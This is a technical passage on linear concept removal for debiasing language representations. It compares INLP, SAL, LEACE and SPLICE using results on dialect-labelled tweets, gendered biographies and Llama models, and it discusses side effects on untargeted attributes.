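Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on tweets already labelled as happy or sad from their emojis, and as African American English or Standard American English. The data always contain equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and of each dialect, but the proportion of each dialect within each sentiment varies. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African American English, so δ is 0.6. The gap in the table is the difference in true-positive rates between the dialects.

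| Ratio | δ | Sentiment accuracy, before removal | After removal | Gap, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Removing dialect lowered accuracy by one point without correlation and by 17 points at δ = 0.6. The results on Correlated MPI3D followed the same pattern, with shape as the target instead of sentiment.

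The 17-point drop in accuracy has two causes. Accuracy before removal rises with δ, which suggests that the test tweets have the same correlation as the training tweets and that dialect is a clue to sentiment. A classifier that ignored dialect would presumably score about 76% at every ratio, so about eight of the 17 points come from losing that clue, as the method intends, and the other nine come from damage to the information about sentiment.

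This damage was probably avoidable. In these tests, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each dialect classifier only on tweets with the same sentiment. In the example above, this would hold Y constant, so the groups would differ only along v, and removing v would leave the label intact. But INLP removes one direction per round, and the later directions contain little information about dialect and may be useful for sentiment. At the ratio of 0.8, the first 180 rounds greatly reduced the gap and hardly affected accuracy, while further rounds lowered both. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice of the number of rounds as somewhat arbitrary.

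A single, better-chosen projection may be enough. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removing only the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the other relationships between words less.

### Removing an attribute while protecting the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured how much information about a label remains after a single projection. They used short biographies, where the label was whether the person is a professor and S was gender, and raised δ from 0 to 0.8 in the training data. They compared two existing methods, SAL and LEACE. SAL uses the perpendicular projection described above to remove the direction that separates the groups. LEACE removes the same direction with the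 projection that changes the vectors least overall.

At δ = 0.8, only 7% of the label's linear signal (the squared length of its covariance with the vectors) remained after LEACE, and 0.1% after SAL. The SAL figure implies that the directions for "professor" and gender were only about two degrees apart. In the perpendicular example above, they would be 13 degrees apart at this δ, and 5% of the signal would survive. The model had therefore aligned the two properties more closely than the correlation alone would, perhaps because Holstege and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the correlated biographies.

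Their own method, SPLICE, removes the direction that separates the groups, with the added condition that the label's covariance with the vectors stays exactly the same. To do this, it projects the vectors at an angle instead of perpendicularly. On a test set where gender and profession were uncorrelated, SPLICE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL at strong correlations, and its lead grew with the correlation. It also did better on a second dataset, where the label was whether a comment was toxic and S was the comment's language.

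SPLICE does not recover lost information, however. In the example, it keeps the same number, Y − δS, and multiplies both it and the noise by 2.1 at δ = 0.6 and by 4.6 at δ = 0.8. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if a user retrains the final linear classifier without a penalty on large weights, all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions. The scaling helps only when the user retrains with such a penalty or doesn't retrain at all. In their tests, SPLICE's advantage disappeared as the penalty approached zero.

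On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions and the correlations found in the data, the choice between LEACE, SAL and SPLICE hardly mattered. After retraining, accuracy was between 81.5% and 81.6% for all three methods, the same as without removal. The gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell only from 14.2 points to about 13. These methods equalise the groups only over the whole population, which does not guarantee equal true-positive rates. In an earlier study, INLP roughly halved a similar gap on this corpus, from 0.184 to 0.095, but lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the language model differently.

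Practitioners don't normally retrain the last layer of a large language model after each edit, so SPLICE could be more useful there. Holstege and colleagues tested it on three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to remove the effect of the stereotype score and keep that of the factual score. All three methods reduced the effect of the stereotype score to about the same level. The table gives the factor by which a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she".

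| Model | No removal | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SAL and LEACE weakened the factual information along with the stereotype, as expected from the geometry. SPLICE preserved the factual information better, but in the two Llama 2 models it overshot, increasing the effect by more than half. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to the last nine layers of the smallest model, the factor rose to 78. Such an increase is also a side effect, even if it looks like an improvement in a test that rewards factual gender.

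### Attributes that nobody meant to change

Most of these tests measure only the sensitive attribute and one label. Studies that look further give mixed results.

Removing gender from word vectors did little harm to the other information in them. Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP brought the similarities between pairs of words closer to human judgements, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489 on one standard test. They suspect that gender had distorted the similarities between ordinary words. First names did get new neighbours, apparently because shared gender had kept the old ones close. The word nearest to "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson", and the word nearest to "Sophia" changed from "Anna" to "Hagia".

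Results were worse for language models in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models and measured racial, religious, professional and gender bias with StereoSet, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences and whether it prefers sensible sentences to meaningless ones. The techniques sometimes reduced the kind of bias they targeted, but they frequently increased other kinds or made the models less coherent.

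This differs from the slight decline on MPI3D, but the two results are compatible. Race, religion, profession and gender are all linked in ordinary text, so none of them is unrelated to the others in the way that attributes in a controlled split can be. The loss of coherence is harder to attribute to correlation, since coherent sentences aren't specific to any one group, and it looks more like general damage from the techniques. Separating the effect of correlation from general damage would require text in which the untargeted attribute is independent of the targeted one.

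When several attributes predict the same label, suppressing one of these shortcuts can make a model rely more on another, as Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) note in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*. Their CelebA test reverses the usual roles, with gender as the label and lipstick and heavy make-up as the attributes to ignore. Those two attributes have a correlation of 0.80, so a network that can no longer use lipstick loses little by switching to make-up. Their method trains a separate encoder for each known shortcut, then fine-tunes the main network with a penalty on using any of them. They report gains of up to 8% in worst-group accuracy, but the method requires labels for every shortcut during training.

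Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, instead remove several attributes at once without labels for any of them. Their task is to predict whether readers found an answer on the Stack Exchange forums helpful. They remove the directions along which the answers vary together with the writers' descriptions of themselves, rather than the direction for gender or country. Across the models they tested, this often reduced the differences between groups as much as removal with explicit labels did, and sometimes more, but it could lower accuracy in predicting helpfulness.

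Such a loss is expected when a profile contains legitimate clues of helpfulness. One author in the data mentions a linguistics degree, which probably improves their answers about English usage, and one of the benchmark's attributes is the author's reputation, which comes from earlier answers that readers liked. Shao and colleagues also built balanced subsets, in which each combination of attribute and helpfulness makes up a quarter of the data. The base-rate gap in these subsets is zero, so any accuracy lost on them comes from the method, or from other information in the profiles that it removed.
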